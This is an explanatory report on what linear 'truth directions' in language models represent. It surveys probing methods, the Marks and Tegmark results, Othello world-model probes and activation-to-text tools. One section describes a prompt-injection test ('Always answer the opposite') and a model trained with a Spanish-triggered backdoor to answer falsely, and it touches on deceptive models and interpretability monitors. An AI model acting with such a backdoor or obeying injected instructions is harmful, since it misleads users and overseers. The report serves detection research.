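# Does a truth direction in a language model encode a proposition, an attitude or familiarity?

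## What a truth direction is, and what a belief consists of

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. A language model predicts text by computing, from the words so far, a probability for each word that could come next. This task is not defined in terms of truth, but a researcher who records the numbers a model computes while processing "The city of Paris is in France" can often use a simple calculation on them to tell that the sentence is true. The same calculation often works on sentences about quite different subjects.

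Researchers disagree about what a truth direction represents. It might be part of the model's representation of a particular fact, such as that Paris is in France. It might be a general mark of acceptance that can attach to any content. Or it might only reflect how closely a sentence resembles much of the model's training text. Anyone who hopes to detect a model's lies by inspecting its internals needs to know which, and the question is hard to state properly without some idea of how these models work and what a belief is.

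### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it and the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. A token's list at a given layer is its activation. The weights stay the same across inputs, but activations exist only while the model processes a particular input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

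An activation is a list of 4,096 numbers that fixes a point in a space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, and the same arithmetic works in both. A direction in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the statement's score, which is how far the point lies along the direction.

A statement has many tokens, so a researcher has to choose which token's activation to use. In these models information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the activation at the last token, usually the full stop, can reflect the whole sentence. Most work on the subject now starts from an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024). When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the activations sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China"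 clustered together whether they were true or false.

### Two ways to find a direction

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as true or false. A linear probe classifies by a single score of the kind just described. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. A simple probe is preferable because a more powerful classifier can learn the task itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) lists this problem among the standard reasons to distrust a high probe accuracy.

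The easiest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Collect activations for a set of true statements and a set of false ones, average each set, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

score(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

In these formulas, μ₊ is the average activation of the true statements, μ₋ is the average activation of the false ones, θ is the direction, and x is the activation of the statement being tested. Researchers usually first subtract the overall average from every activation, so that zero marks the midpoint. A positive score then counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

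Take four statements, with made-up activations of only three numbers each.

| Statement | Activation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1, 1) | true | +2 |
| Seven is larger than two | (−2, −1, 1) | true | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (2, −1, −1) | false | −2 |
| Seven is smaller than two | (−2, 1, −1) | false | −2 |

The two true activations average to (0, 0, 1) and the two false ones to (0, 0, −1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (0, 0, 2). The score for "Paris is in France" is 2×0 + 1×0 + 1×2 = 2, and the other three scores are calculated the same way. The first number in each activation marks the topic, positive for geography and negative for arithmetic. It averages to zero in both groups because the two topics appear equally often among the true and the false statements.

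The second number is more troublesome because it rises with truth in the sentences about Paris and falls with truth in the comparisons. Suppose a researcher had trained on the Paris sentences alone. The means for true and false sentences would be (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1), the direction would be (0, 2, 2), and the Paris sentences would score +4 and −4. But the true comparison would score −2 + 2 = 0, and the false one 2 − 2 = 0. More sentences about Paris would not have exposed the problem, since the second and third numbers always agree there.

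Logistic regression, the other common method, starts from a guess at the direction and improves it. The probe turns the score into a probability,

p(true) = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and a computer adjusts w in small steps to reduce the total penalty

L(w) = −Σ [ y log σ(w · x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w · x)) ],

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the sum runs over the training statements. The penalty is small when the probe gives a high probability to the right label. Poulis and colleagues define the truth direction at a layer as the w that comes out of this procedure.

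On the four statements above, both methods give the same direction. They can differ when an unrelated feature overlaps with truth. Suppose the true activations are (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the false ones are (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). Truth shifts a point by (2, 0), which is also the difference of means. Logistic regression, if trained long enough, settles on a multiple of (2, −1), because the unrelated feature moves points along (1, 2) and so doesn't change their score along (2, −1). This direction separates the four points by a wider margin, but it describes the effect of truth on an activation less accurately. Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of means for this reason, and they also found that pushing activations along its directions had more effect on a model's answers.

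### The experiment of Marks and Tegmark

Linear probes from two earlier groups had suggested that language models contain what Marks and Tegmark called a "truth direction". But several of those probes failed on simple variations, such as sentences containing the word "not", so they may have detected something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark followed the pattern of the Paris example. They trained a probe on one topic, then tried it on another that shared nothing with the first except that its statements were true or false.

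They wrote plain, uncontroversial statements from templates. There were 1,496 about cities ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 each of "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. For the false city statements, they chose countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" would not be true more often than the rest. Further sets added "not" to the city and Spanish statements or joined two city statements with "and" or "or". Three rougher collections from other researchers supplied more varied claims, some debatable ("Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true). They also built a set of text with no truth value to control for how probable the wording was.

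The researchers used the three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They gave each model only the statement, without asking it to judge the statement. In the 13-billion-weight model, they took the activation over the closing punctuation at layer 15. They had chosen this position by swapping activations between runs and checking which swaps changed the model's answer.

Before training any probe, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variance. In the two larger models, true and false statements from the template sets formed separate groups. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the presence of the token "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each split into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model,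 both split in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract features of their input, including something like truth.

People cite the paper for its finding that, in the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy. This held for every training method the researchers used.

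As a baseline for the probes, Garg trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without a language model. Within each number set, these classifiers reach 99% accuracy for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", presumably because a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe's high accuracy on the number sets it was trained on is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth. Transfer between topics is a much better test. The table compares Garg's wording-only accuracies with the published accuracies of the difference-of-means probes, with 0.5 being chance.

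| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | 13-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish words, with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities, with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. The 0.97 therefore has to come from something the model computes. The last two rows are at least as informative. A wording-only classifier that learns from "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cues for truth are reversed between the two sets. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe does almost as badly, which strongly suggests that it had found much the same cue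 as the classifier. The 70-billion-parameter model does no better than guessing on the same transfer, and its city probe does worse than guessing once the sentences contain "not".

The experiment supports the claim that, in sufficiently large models, training a probe on statements together with their opposites can yield a direction that separates true from false across several unrelated topics. It does not show that every probe with high accuracy on true and false statements has found a truth direction. Training on opposites works for the reason shown in the Paris example, where including both topics cancelled the misleading second number.

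Truth directions also vary by layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer and found that, from the early to middle layers onward, the probes almost perfectly separated true from false sentences that rest on a single fact. They separated true from false equations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", only in much later layers. For the simple factual sentences, the directions from late layers resembled one another but differed from those in early layers. A model's "truth direction" is shorthand for a family of directions that differ in how well they carry over from one task to another.

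Another difficulty, separate from accuracy, is that the labels in all these experiments come from the world, while the probe has to find something in the model. A model cannot represent as true a fact it has never learned. For statements as easy as "Paris is in France", what is true, what the model takes to be true and what most people say are the same, so a probe for any one of these is also a probe for the others. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not distinguish truth from close alternatives such as "commonly believed". If the direction has to do with what a model takes to be true, it has to do with something like belief, which has parts.

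### Proposition and attitude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something, roughly, as taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. Most philosophers analyse belief as a relation between a believer and a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that someone who believes that the earth moves has a true belief if and only if the earth does move. The attitude is the stance a person takes towards the proposition. One person can hope that it will rain tomorrow, another can fear it and a third can believe it, and all three have attitudes towards the same proposition.

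In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this old distinction to neural networks. He argues that knowing which content is active inside an AI system is not enough to explain what the system does. One system might believe that lenders often refuse members of some group, and another might have the goal of making this true. The two would represent the same proposition but behave very differently.

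Supposition is the attitude that makes truth directions hardest to interpret. In Chalmers's example, a person supposes that it is raining, infers that the match will be cancelled, and concludes only that *if* it is raining, the match will be cancelled. The person treats rain as a fact during the argument but does not take an umbrella afterwards. Supposing a proposition allows similar inferences to believing it, but leads to different actions and assertions.

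Philosophers sometimes use the metaphor of a "belief box" to distinguish believing a proposition from merely representing it. On one influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, to believe a proposition is to have a representation of it in the box, where it is available for drawing conclusions and planning. When someone entertains an idea and rejects it, the representation is in their mind but not in the box. Language models are constantly in this position. To process "Paris is in Japan", a model has to represent Paris, Japan and the claim that connects them, so finding that content in its activations is no evidence that the model accepts it.

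Chalmers also distinguishes stored beliefs from active ones. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. That belief is dispositional, and its counterpart in a neural network would lie in the weights. When the person actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgment is occurrent, and its counterpart would lie in the activations.

A belief stored in a model can affect its responses to some prompts but not to related ones. Chalmers discusses work in which Meng and colleagues altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a changed belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

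A probe works on activations, so at best it detects a judgment that the model forms when it processes a statement. Researchers have to infer the stored belief from that judgment. The inference is usually safe for Paris and France, but less so when the form of the question changes the answer, as it did with the tower.

Chalmers thinks we can set aside the question of whether a language model has a mind. A thermostat has no mind, but in a plain sense it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. He proposes to speak of generalised attitudes, which a system can have because of how its states work. This report uses "belief" in that functional sense. A model believes a proposition when some state inside it carries the information that the proposition is true and the model's answers and inferences depend on that state. This definition leaves consciousness aside. The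 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, even for humans, some theorists allow attitudes that never become conscious, and gives a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of their own language as a possible example.

Both halves of that definition come from Chalmers's survey of theories about what fixes the content of an internal state. Some theories appeal to information, meaning what the state correlates with, and others to use, meaning what it causes. A probe alone gives evidence only of information. Evidence of use comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes what the model then does.

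### Three readings of the direction

Some probes identify a particular proposition. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes for the state of individual squares, for instance whether there is a black tile on e4. A positive result from such a probe identifies both the proposition and its apparent truth on the board. A single truth probe, by contrast, is used for every statement and returns one number. In the example above, "Paris is in France" and "Seven is larger than two" both score +2, so the score alone doesn't identify which of the two the model was processing.

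On the **proposition reading**, the direction is part of how the model represents a particular proposition it holds true, just as a tile's position is part of how it represents a game board. "Paris is in France" scores high because the model represents that fact.

On the **attitude reading**, the direction marks whatever content is active as accepted, much as the belief box can hold any representation. The content itself is encoded elsewhere in the activation.

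On the **familiarity reading**, the direction measures how well a statement matches text or associations in the model's training data. It separates true statements from false ones because, for example, people write "Paris" near "France" far more often than near "Japan".

The readings agree about most easy statements, which is why a high accuracy on easy statements cannot choose between them. They come apart in four kinds of case:

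| Test case | Proposition reading | Attitude reading | Familiarity reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truth on a topic absent from the probe's training | High only where the new proposition's representation shares a component with the old ones | High | High if truths on that topic are also familiar statements |
| An obscure truth that the model has learned | High | High | Low |
| A popular myth that the model rejects | Low | Low | High |
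| A falsehood that the model supposes for the sake of argument | Low | High while the supposition lasts | Low, unless the supposition itself makes the sentence likely |

The obscure truth might be "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish", from the rougher collections that Marks and Tegmark used, and the myth might be "Bats are blind". These cases can distinguish the familiarity reading from the proposition and attitude readings only if there is independent evidence of what the model has learned. Without it, a low score for the Rudbeck sentence might just mean that the model never learned the fact.

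Transfer to a new topic should separate the proposition reading from the attitude reading. The accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish words counts against the crudest proposition reading, on which every belief has its own code, though a defender can reply that representations of different propositions may share parts. The accuracy of 0.07 when a probe trained on "larger than" is tested on "smaller than" is a problem for the attitude reading, because a mark that attaches to any content should not flip when the comparison does. Defenders of that reading have to say that the probe picked up something else in a narrow training set, which the wording-only results make quite plausible.

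Testing a supposed falsehood may not separate the attitude reading from the proposition reading, because "acceptance" could mean belief alone or include supposing as well. If a model supposes that Paris is in Japan and the score for "Paris is in Japan" rises, that supports the broad version of the attitude reading, which includes supposing. If the score stays low, the result fits both the narrow version and the proposition reading.

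## The reading on which the direction represents the proposition believed

The best support for the proposition reading comes from probes that identify particular facts. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe for all statements, but other researchers have trained probes for propositions as specific as "the key is in the chest". These probes show that a network's activations can represent a particular proposition in a form that a simple classifier can detect and that the network later uses.

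### Probes for facts about a situation

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) examined whether the activations of two early language models, BART and T5, reflect changes in a situation that a text implies but doesn't state. Some of their short texts came from text adventure games, with rooms, chests, doors and keys. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is then empty, even though no sentence says so. Other texts listed the coloured liquids in a row of beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them.

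Their probe takes the model's average activation over the words that mention an object, such as "chest", and a proposition, such as "the chest is open". The researchers turned the proposition into a list of numbers by running the sentence through the same model. In the games, the probe labels the proposition true, false or unknown. With T5, it got everything about an object right 97% of the time, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state. It got the whole situation right 54% of the time, compared with 11% for a network with random weights. It did worse on the beakers, recovering the full contents of every beaker in 14% of cases.

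The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information. They ran it on one text that empties the first beaker and another that empties the second, then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second run into the first. Neither text empties both beakers. After the change, 75% of the instructions that T5 wrote made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unaltered runs.

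Othello, the board game in Chalmers's example, is a cleaner case. Players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and they trap and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least a fifth of the squares, but more flexible probes were wrong on fewer than 2%.

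They then changed the activations so that the probe gave a different state for one square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per position, against 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the predictions cannot have come from positions memorized in training.

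Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, worked out why the linear probes had failed. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which changes every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for the colours never exceeded 75%. The new probes have one direction for each state of each square, 192 in all. Adding the "mine" direction for one square to the activations changed the predicted moves, with 0.10 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello games, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

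Late in the game, the network often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are left, it has simpler ways to find those moves than through the full board, although interventions on its representation of the board still change its moves at that stage.

An Othello direction fits the proposition reading very well, because it corresponds to one proposition and interventions show that the network relies on that direction. But representing beliefs this way takes a separate direction for each proposition, which is feasible for the 64 squares of an Othello board but not for everything a language model might believe.

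### Building a proposition from its parts

One way round this problem is to look for the parts of a proposition and then work out which belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using the instruction-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. A shorter example, with only the countries, is "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."

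The method starts with a name probe, which has one direction for each name on a fixed list. Each direction is the average activation for that name minus the average over all the names. At each token, the probe picks the name with the highest score, or no name if every score is below a threshold. Similar probes pick out countries, occupations and foods. Together, the probes identify Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but they do not yet show who lives in which country.

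To connect them, the researchers relied on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that the activation over a name or a country is roughly the sum of two parts:

activation(Alice) = content(Alice) + tag(Alice)

activation(Laos) = content(Laos) + tag(Laos)

The content part depends on the word. The tag depends on which person the word goes with, so Alice's tag matches the one for Laos and Bob's matches the one for Peru. Feng and colleagues located these tags in 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of each activation, a space they call the binding subspace. They first blended the two people's tags, so that the model could only guess where Alice lives. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name's activation and one to a country's, made the right answers more likely again. The directions of those changes define the subspace.

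The last step compares tags. Suppose each tag has only two numbers, with (1, 0) for Alice, (0, 1) for Bob and (0.9, 0.2) for Laos. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0.9 for Laos with Alice and 0.2 for Laos with Bob, so the method outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The real comparison also gives some dimensions more weight than others. The method chooses the relation by the kind of word, so a country always yields "lives in" and a food always yields "likes to eat".

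To check that the model uses the tags, the researchers swapped two names' activations within the binding subspace. The model then swapped the two people's countries in its answers. Swapping activations within a random subspace never did this without also disturbing the content.

The table compares the probes' output with the model's own answers to questions about the text. The measure is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either. The researchers trained the probes only on the simple sentences.

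| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The same facts as a short story | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| The story in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short story, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Story in Spanish, after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Story in Spanish, model with a backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

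The score depends heavily on the binding step. With a random subspace in place of the real one, the score on simple sentences falls to 0.33, about what guessing would give. With six facts and two people, a guesser gets three right on average, so three propositions appear in both the guessed and correct lists and nine appear in at least one, which gives 3/9.

The instruction to answer the opposite is a prompt injection, an instruction that someone slips into the text a model processes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Here the researchers had trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish. They also tested for gender bias, using texts that stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. They compared the model's answers with the probes, which measured how strongly the model bound the occupation to "male" or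 "female". Both were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the probes were much less affected. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model represents the text, before it answers any question.

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully and then report it unfaithfully. The backdoor test is the best evidence for this, because the probes still recovered most of the facts after extra training had changed the model's weights, but they got all six right in only 9% of those texts. The injection test is less demanding because "Always answer the opposite" contains no information about Alice, so any method that matches names with countries in the text should give the same result with or without it. Feng and colleagues' method became less reliable with three people, when the tags of the second and third were hard to tell apart.

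If the aim is to find beliefs, the method has a larger gap, because none of its steps checks whether the text asserts the proposition. "Alice has never lived in Laos" also contains a name and a country that belong together, so the method as described would presumably still output LivesIn(Alice, Laos). It identifies a proposition without showing whether the model accepts it. A truth probe has the opposite shortcoming, because it doesn't identify the proposition.

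### One score for every proposition

In the made-up example from the previous section, "Paris is in France" (2, 1, 1) and "Seven is larger than two" (−2, −1, 1) both score +2 along the truth direction (0, 0, 2). The two activations differ only in their first two coordinates, which don't affect the score. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, there are 4,095 independent ways for two activations to differ without changing the score. If the model's activations determine which proposition it accepts, they must do so through the parts that don't affect the score.

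This is the central objection to the proposition reading, and I think it succeeds against the claim that a high score amounts to a belief in a particular proposition. But the model could still have a separate code for each belief, because the method for finding truth directions would remove the content either way. "My disc is on e4" is true in some games and false in others, so a probe can learn from examples of both. "Paris is in France" is true whatever text the model is processing, so there are no false examples with the same content. The researcher therefore has to pool many different statements, and averaging over them with their topics balanced cancels the subject matter.

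A defender of the proposition reading can reply that the proposition is the whole activation, and that the direction is only one part of it. The rest of the activation certainly carries content, as the cluster of statements ending in "China" showed. But the attitude reading also says that the content lies elsewhere in the activation, so this reply threatens to make the two readings identical. They differ only if the mark of acceptance itself depends on the content. Writing x(p) for the activation when the model accepts the proposition p, the two possibilities are

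attitude reading: x(p) = content(p) + m

proposition reading: x(p) = content(p) + m(p)

where m is the same for every proposition and m(p) varies. The made-up activations contain some of each. Subtracting the false Paris statement from the true one gives (0, 2, 2), and the same subtraction for the number comparisons gives (0, −2, 2). They share the third number and differ in the second. The high transfer accuracies that Marks and Tegmark found are evidence that real models have a shared part. The failures of transfer could come from a part that varies with content. They could also come from cues in the wording, as Garg's classifiers suggest.

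Another reply appeals to truth directions that work only for some kinds of statement. The probe trained only on the Paris sentences gave the true one +4 and both number comparisons 0, so a score of +4 carries some information about the subject. But that information is limited, because a direction that works for cities gives a high score to hundreds of different truths about cities. Picking out a single truth would require a separate direction for every proposition, as in the Othello approach.

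A defender of this reading might say that the token's position determines which proposition the score is about. A score at the full stop after "Paris is in France" concerns Paris and France because that sentence has just ended. This is true, but it doesn't help a researcher who chose the sentence, because the content then comes from the researcher's notes and not from the direction. The model might also use position, since later tokens can draw on information from each earlier token separately. A mark at that full stop could then work like a tick beside one line of a list. But the tick would look the same beside every line, which is what the attitude reading describes.

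Position is also an unreliable guide to content. In the beaker texts of Li, Nye and Andreas, the words describing one beaker carried almost no information about the others, but in the adventure games, a probe for one object scored only one to three percentage points lower when it used the words for an unrelated object. A single position can also cover more than one claim, as the full stop does in "Paris is in France and seven is smaller than two".

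Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, studied sentences of this kind. They found that they could decode the truth value of each half separately from the truth value of the whole, and that intervening on one half affected the truth value of the whole. Both results support the view that models represent individual propositions, because neither would be possible if the model represented only a single truth value for the sentence. The results are less decisive about what the direction represents. They support the proposition reading if each half has its own direction, but the attitude reading explains them equally well if the model uses one direction for both halves at different places.

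### What probing leaves out

Chalmers judges probes against an ambitious standard he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running record of all of a system's important attitudes, each with its content. One entry for a chess program might record a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. A truth score supplies at most the attitude in such an entry, without its content.

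Chalmers has reservations about using probes to build the log. To train a probe, researchers must already know the right answers. They can calculate these for Othello or a small invented world, but this is much harder for realistic cases. Probing suits belief-like states, but it is not clear how to extend it to goals without independent information about the system's goals.

He also objects that researchers have to choose the propositions in advance and train a separate probe for each, so the method can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. In the Othello work, for example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for black and white discs, and their linear probes missed a fact that the network represented linearly under another description. The binding method of Feng and colleagues still needs someone to write lists of names, countries and foods, but it builds propositions out of concepts.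 Chalmers thinks this goes some way towards meeting the objection, though he calls the method "highly regimented" and far from open-ended.

The same truth probe works on any statement, but it avoids the objection only because somebody supplies the statement. When a model works something out without writing it down, there may be no sentence that the score applies to, and a high score would not show what the model had accepted.

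### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools translate activations into words, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a proposition first. Demand for them is growing. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on near-term safety work, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team is finding such translation feasible and already bases monitors on these tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

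*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a single activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the real ones. That also supports the defender's claim that a whole activation is rich in content.

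In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The descriptions therefore capture something the model uses, at least some of the time.

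Their main weakness is invented detail. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a particular king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's theme, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes. This is a serious limitation for identifying a proposition, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have much the same theme. The training also rewards only reconstruction. If acceptance accounts for only a small part of an activation, a description could leave it out with little effect on the reward.

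A related tool, the Jacobian lens, returns the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But a list of concepts does not by itself specify a proposition. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

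The tool most directly relevant to truth directions is a model that Feng (2026) trained, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, to take a direction and write text whose activations point along it as closely as possible. Anyone can check the text by running it through the original model and measuring how closely its activations align with the direction. In Feng's tests, the generated text activated 89% of a set of features held out of training.

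It would be interesting to give the tool a truth direction. If the direction encodes a proposition, the texts the tool returns should share a subject. If it encodes an attitude, they should cover unrelated subjects and consist of things the model accepts. If it registers familiarity, they should be stock phrases and well-worn claims, including popular myths that the model rejects. It would also be sensible to try a direction trained only on sentences about cities, since the tool should return texts about cities if it can detect subject matter in a truth direction at all.

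## The reading on which the direction marks an attitude

The attitude reading needs a mark of acceptance that is the same for every proposition. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a mechanism that would provide one. The model would tag a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and use the tag along with other information to determine its output. The idea resembles the older "belief box", except that an accepted sentence carries a tag instead of sitting in a box.

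Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model's task of predicting the next word does not rule out its having anything like beliefs. Some critics think it does, but they confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it, according to Herrmann and Levinstein. Natural selection favours reproduction, not knowledge, but humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. Similarly, a model may predict text about the world more easily if it keeps track of what is true.

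Researchers look for the tag inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly for language models. An economist can offer a person a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and the choice shows which the person thinks is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and change every number the model computes, and nobody can examine or alter a human brain in that much detail.

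### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the tag to be right about most statements on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone learning an unknown language similarly begins by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, without assuming they are right about monetary policy. Accuracy also matters because, if true beliefs help explain why a model performs well, whatever researchers identify as its beliefs should be mostly true.

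High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Researchers have to use claims that nobody disputes, which rules out "humans have free will". Among undisputed claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe for either property would get a perfect score, even on a larger set of undisputed claims. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which relied on accuracy alone, failed on sentences containing "not".

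Coherence requires a probe to assign consistent probabilities to related statements. If p(s) is the probability it assigns to a statement s, then p(not s) should be close to 1 − p(s), and p(s and t) should not exceed p(s). Two sentences that describe the same situation, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get about the same score. Unlike accuracy, coherence can be tested without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

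Coherence can't distinguish the truth from a consistent set of falsehoods. In the world of *The Lord of the Rings*, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true, its negation is false, and any "and" or "or" sentence built from such claims behaves as logic requires. A direction that tracked truth in that world would be perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about any possible world. They had also found that a method by Burns and colleagues, which searches for a direction using a version of coherence, was fragile in practice.

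Uniformity requires a model to use the same tag, decoded in the same way, across different subjects. If a model stored truth along one line for every subject but reversed the sign for some of them, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two ways of encoding truth. The second number in the made-up activations for Paris and seven works this way. Its value can't be interpreted without knowing what the sentence is about, so neither a researcher nor a later layer of the model could use it as a general sign of acceptance. The number comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 were close to a real example.

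Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly so that researchers can find and interpret the representation, and they expect better methods to uncover uniform schemes that simple probes miss. For example, a model might judge A, then B, and only at a later layer judge "A and B". The scheme would still be uniform if researchers could predict which layer to examine for which sentence. A model with no such scheme could still have piecemeal beliefs. The attitude reading is stricter, because it requires the mark to be the same whatever the content. In the notation used for the two readings, a mark that changes sign with the subject is written m(p), not m.

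Use requires the tag to influence the output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for going out in the rain. A researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the tag. Use is the hardest criterion to test, because the effects of a belief depend on what else is going on in the system. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

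### How general the mark is

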